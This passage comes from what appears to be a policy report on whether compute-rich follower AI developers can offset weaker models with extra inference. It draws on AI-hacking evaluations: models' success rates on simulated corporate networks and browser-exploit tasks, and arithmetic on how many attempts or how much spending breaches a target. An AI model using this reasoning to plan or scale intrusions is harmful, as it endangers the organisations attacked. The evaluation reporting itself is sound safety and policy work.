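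A series of failures doesn't prove that success is impossible. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail 12 times in a row 54% of the time. It would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's median success, 59 attempts would cost about $25,000. A model with a 0.1% success rate would need about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, at a cost of about $1.3 million, which a government could easily afford.

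Sol's results on smaller tasks make it plausible that its success rate is low but not zero. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol succeeded on average 94% of the time on individual network-attack tasks and 85% of the time on tasks that involve finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. If breaking into Zero Energy took 20 steps, each with an 85% chance of success, Sol would complete all of them in about 4% of attempts. It would then have a 62% chance of failing 12 times in a row, while a model that never failed a step would always get in. Modest differences on single tasks can therefore lead one model to fail every attempt at a long task and another to succeed every time.

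Sol may instead lack an ability that the task requires. According to Thesis9, AISI found that both Astra models did original security research, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools. If Sol can't do such research, more attempts wouldn't help. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol discovered several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The test therefore shows that a few ordinary attempts by Sol can't replace one by Astra, but it doesn't rule out that a thousand attempts, or much longer ones, could.

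Extra attempts help when a model sometimes succeeds. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. If the early version's success rate is 30%, nine attempts give it a 96% chance of at least one success.

Against a real network, though, a failed attempt can prevent later ones. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker gets in only 20% of the time.

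### Cheaper models in cyber operations

Cheaper models have also become much better at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released from January to September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

The savings can be large on tasks that both models can do. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. The same budget would cover about 45 times as many of these tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro as with Opus 4.5.

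Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says in Johnson's article that users can afford to give cheaper models more time, and that these models then "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". He says this did not work six months earlier, because an open model would get lost on a long, complex task. If he is right, longer runs became worthwhile only once the models could keep track of what they were doing.

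The cheaper models still fall behind on long attacks. On The Last Ones, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and $85 with Opus, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. But if all 70 get stuck at the same step, they achieve little more than a single DeepSeek run. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

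More tokens help on these networks, but less than newer models do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. Ten times the tokens would make up only a small part of that difference.

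The hardest work shows a similar gap. British and American government institutes tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, and it could not complete the most difficult levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

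A follower's cheap models are therefore most useful when the follower can choose its targets. A criminal group can try 10,000 companies and rob the badly protected ones. If its model gets into 1% of them, ten times as many instances can bring ten times as many victims. An intelligence service that wants the secrets of one laboratory cannot switch to an easier target. If the laboratory is well protected, the service may need the best model available, and even that may not be enough. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

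## Who could have more compute but a weaker model

The compute-rich follower has been hypothetical so far in this report. We can identify real companies and countries that come close by comparing who has the most chips with who has the best models.

### Chips and model rankings

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million, a quarter of the total, mainly because it designs its own chips. According to Epoch AI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

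The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates of the chips each developer used rather than owned, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, while Google and Meta use many of the chips they own for advertising, search or cloud customers.

The last column draws on two rankings. The first, from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), combines scores on difficult tests. The second, from Arena, is based on which of two anonymous answers users prefer. Its results for late November come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

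| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Relative to Anthropic | Best model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.5 times | Second on the Intelligence Index |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.3 times | Third on the index, first on Arena |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1 | First on the index, seventh on Arena |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.8 times | Fourth on Arena |
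| SpaceXAI, developer of Grok | 0.62 million | 0.5 times | Not in the index's top six in October |

The chip estimates are nearly a year older than the rankings and very uncertain. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The Arena scores are also close together. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 24 points, so users would prefer Gemini's answer about 53% of the time.

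No developer in the table clearly combines much more compute with a much weaker model. Most companies with larger fleets and lower-ranked models rent chips to others.

### Companies that own more chips than their labs use

If Google gave its AI lab every chip it owned, the lab would have about four times Anthropic's compute. In October, Google's best model was also clearly weaker, scoring 50 on a new version of the Intelligence Index, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later, Google's new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59, so Google no longer needed extra inference to match Opus. By then, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had moved ahead of both.

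Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, twice what Anthropic used. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites estimates that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's AI compute went to recommending posts and ads, which is how Meta makes its money.

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned roughly a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI considers Microsoft's and Amazon's own labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. Amazon appears to be the best example of a company with more compute but a weaker model, since its Ergo model was about six months behind the leaders at release. However, Amazon rents a large share of its chips to Anthropic, the leader, so its own lab can't use them. At the end of 2025, those chips included around 500,000 H100 equivalents on one campus in Indiana.

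SpaceX made a similar choice in 2026, when it agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, for up to $15 billion a year. Based on figures for the end of 2025, the deal would cut SpaceXAI's compute from about half of Anthropic's to about a fifth, though SpaceX is also expanding a second site.

These deals make commercial sense. If a chip earns $3 an hour running the leader's model and $2 running its owner's, the leader can rent it for $2.50 and both companies gain $0.50 an hour. A company with many chips and a weak model therefore has a strong reason to rent its chips to the leader instead of running its own model on them.

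### Governments with open models

A government might want to keep its data private, or to use a system that no foreign company can switch off. It can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on its own machines, and it may not care whether another model would earn more per chip.

Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not list governments separately, so they don't show how many chips each government has. But a government could use more compute than a leading company on one problem even if it had fewer chips overall. Suppose a government has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and uses them all on a single intelligence question. If Anthropic used 1% of its chips, or about 12,000 H100 equivalents, on the same question, the government would be using about eight times as much compute. It would lose that advantage if Anthropic used 10%, or about 120,000.

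### How far behind are the weaker models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on an index that tracks general ability over time. The lag for each open model is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public.

In cybersecurity, AISI followed up its July estimate with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a test on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June, and neither completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while open models have become more capable.

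| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days when its weights came out | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, general ability | 175 days when its weights came out | Raschka |
| Best open models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
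| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 months at release, 5 when its weights came out | AISI |

A follower's lag is shortest on release day and grows by a day every day until the next release. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer. Someone who relied on Moonshot's open models was more than six months behind by the time the K3.1 Pro weights arrived in November.

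The gap between the best open and closed models also depends on the test. It widened from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests that mostly use private questions or answers. Developers may have tuned open models to public tests, or the new tests may require abilities that open models lack. Kimi K3.1 Pro also used a lot of inference to get its scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it wrote 150 million tokens on an earlier version of the index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. The published score may therefore already include some of the gain that a follower expects from adding inference.

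Measuring a model's lag in months can also hide large differences between skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best models did so in 6 or 7. If attempts are independent, ten by Kimi K3 would have about the same chance of at least one success as a single attempt by the best models. But at the hardest level of the browser test mentioned earlier, taking full control of the target, the best models succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded on none, and nobody knows how many more attempts it would need to succeed once.

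### China has good models and few chips

China's developers are in nearly the opposite position from the compute-rich follower. Their models are only months behind the leading ones, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five large American owners had about 14 times as much. Together, Chinese companies owned roughly as much compute as Anthropic was using.

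These estimates leave out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Researchers think smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, which might add about a tenth to China's total. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips, The Decoder reports. But Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to approach the American total.

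Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least by the chips' rated speed, which may overstate their actual performance. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell its more advanced H200 chips to China. Chinese companies would need to own nearly five times as much compute as they did at the end of 2025 to have four times what Anthropic used then.

A shortage of chips seems to have limited how many copies China can run more than it has limited the quality of its best models. One possible reason is that developers without enough chips to run millions of copies can still improve their models by learning from published methods and rivals' outputs. Kratsios, for example, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable model.

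### Are the real ratios large enough?

By the estimates given earlier, making up for a three-month lag takes 1.3 to 4 times the leader's inference compute, and making up for a six-month lag takes 1.7 to 18 times. The low figures are based only on improvements in algorithms, and the high ones on the recent pace of progress in hacking.

DeepMind and OpenAI have 1.3 to 1.5 times Anthropic's compute, which could make up for a three-month lag only on the most favourable estimate. Google's whole fleet has 4.2 times Anthropic's compute, which would make up for a three-month lag on every estimate, but not a six-month lag at the recent pace of progress in hacking. Extra compute doesn't help on tasks that the weaker model can't do at all.

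These ratios use total compute, but a follower could raise its inference compute by training less. Suppose both sides use half their chips for inference and half for research and training. If the follower stops research and training, it can double its inference compute, but it falls another month behind every month. The doubling makes up for nearly eight months of extra lag on the slowest estimate of progress, but less than two months at the recent pace in hacking. Stopping could therefore make sense before a short contest, but not as a long-term strategy.

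### Does compute matter more than the best model?

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that model weights become less valuable as AI relies more on inference. Running a stolen model at the scale of today's leading services would cost the thief much more than training it would have. Open models also become less useful, because their users need a lot of compute to get the best results.

Ord's argument is weaker where a few successes are enough. A criminal group that wants to break into one bank does not need to serve millions of customers, so it could use 100,000 times the normal inference on that task. As Ord points out, this possibility also weakens laws that regulate models by their training compute. Under his rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference has the same effect as about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training. With 10,000 times the inference, a model trained with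 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, although its training used a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

Ord acknowledges that many techniques stop helping long before such a large increase. He also assumed that pre-training would stall or slow down, leaving inference to provide most of the gains. A more serious problem is that better models often gain more from extra inference, as they did in AISI's hacking tests. For work like that, a thief with more chips benefits more from stealing the best weights.

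Tillman believes that compute extrapolation, a model's ability to keep improving when given more compute than it used in training, changes a race between AI developers. Its effect on a follower depends on each model's ceiling, the point at which more compute stops helping. If the follower's model has a ceiling of 20 times its training level, giving it 100 times that level wastes four-fifths of the compute. If the ceiling is 1,000 times, the follower can use all of that compute, and on a few tasks it may achieve results that would otherwise require a new model. But the leader may well have the higher ceiling. The effect could also be small in a race for, say, better military strategy, where a model can't easily recognise partial progress.

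Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, looks at the whole economy instead of single tasks. Heim, who wrote the RAND commentary comparing AI systems to virtual employees, argues that total compute determines how many of them a country can put to work. The distribution of chips supports this view, since China has good models but far less capacity than America to run them. But the number of useful employees also depends on how much compute each one needs. In AISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost far less per task than Claude Opus 4.5. Much of that difference may be profit margin rather than computation, but even a fourfold saving in compute would reduce a 14-to-1 American advantage to 3.5 to 1 on tasks that both models can do.

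Others expect a lead in models to compound, because the best model attracts customers and its developer spends the revenue on more chips, then uses both the chips and the model to build a better successor. Part of this is already visible at Anthropic. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute reportedly doubled in the next quarter, according to Epoch AI.

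The record of open models is the best evidence that the leader's advantage does not keep growing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading lab jumped ahead and others then worked out its methods. The time open models took to match a period's first closed model halved from each period to the next. But by the time they caught up, the leaders had usually released something better. A shorter lag is also not necessarily easier to make up with inference compute. If the lag halves while models improve twice as fast, the follower still needs the same multiple of the leader's compute.

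### How the leader can respond

The leader can use extra inference on only the tasks that matter most. If it gives 1% of its tasks 20 times the usual amount, its total inference compute rises by only 19%. A follower that wants to use ten times as much as the leader on those tasks has to give each one 200 times the usual amount, which triples its total. The leader can also release a model that matches its earlier one at a lower cost. GPT-6.2 Sol scores about the same on the Intelligence Index as GPT-6 Astra did, at about 15% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis). A follower that had planned to match Astra with extra inference now has to compete with Sol's lower cost.

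The leader can also keep its best model internal. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. If a follower is three months behind the public models and the leader's internal model is another three months ahead, the true lag is six months. Each month of lag multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, so doubling the lag squares the ratio. A follower that expected to need 4 times the leader's inference compute would then need 16 times. Secrecy also stops rivals from training on the model's outputs, but a model that nobody can buy brings in no revenue for the next order of chips.

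A leader with money can buy or rent chips, which adds to its own supply and leaves less for everyone else. Epoch AI links purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI to a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips in 2026. When the leader rents from the follower, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, the follower loses the compute that the leader gains. The follower can refuse, but then it gives up the rental income.

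A government can use export controls to restrict a foreign follower's supply of compute, but not a domestic rival's, so they don't protect Anthropic from Google. They may also be less effective against inference than against training, because a follower can run its model on smaller sites, older chips and rented machines abroad, which are harder to count or block than one enormous data centre. China's small share of compute suggests that controls can still keep a country from reaching the total it would need.

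### The advantage has to last

The follower needs extra inference on every task, so it can keep up across a whole economy only if its compute advantage lasts as long as its model is behind.

Even a large compute advantage can shrink quickly if the leader's compute grows faster. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If a follower starts with four times the leader's compute and triples it every year while the leader quadruples its own, the follower's advantage falls to 3 times after one year and 2.25 times after two. Epoch AI does not expect such fast growth to continue indefinitely. Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows.

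Money and electricity also limit the follower. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Ten times as much compute at the same prices would cost a follower about $500 billion a year, roughly half of what all companies together were on course to invest in AI chips and data centres.

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches 12, a follower with equally efficient chips would need 48 gigawatts to have four times as much compute. That much electricity could power about 38 million American homes. A follower restricted to less efficient chips would need even more.
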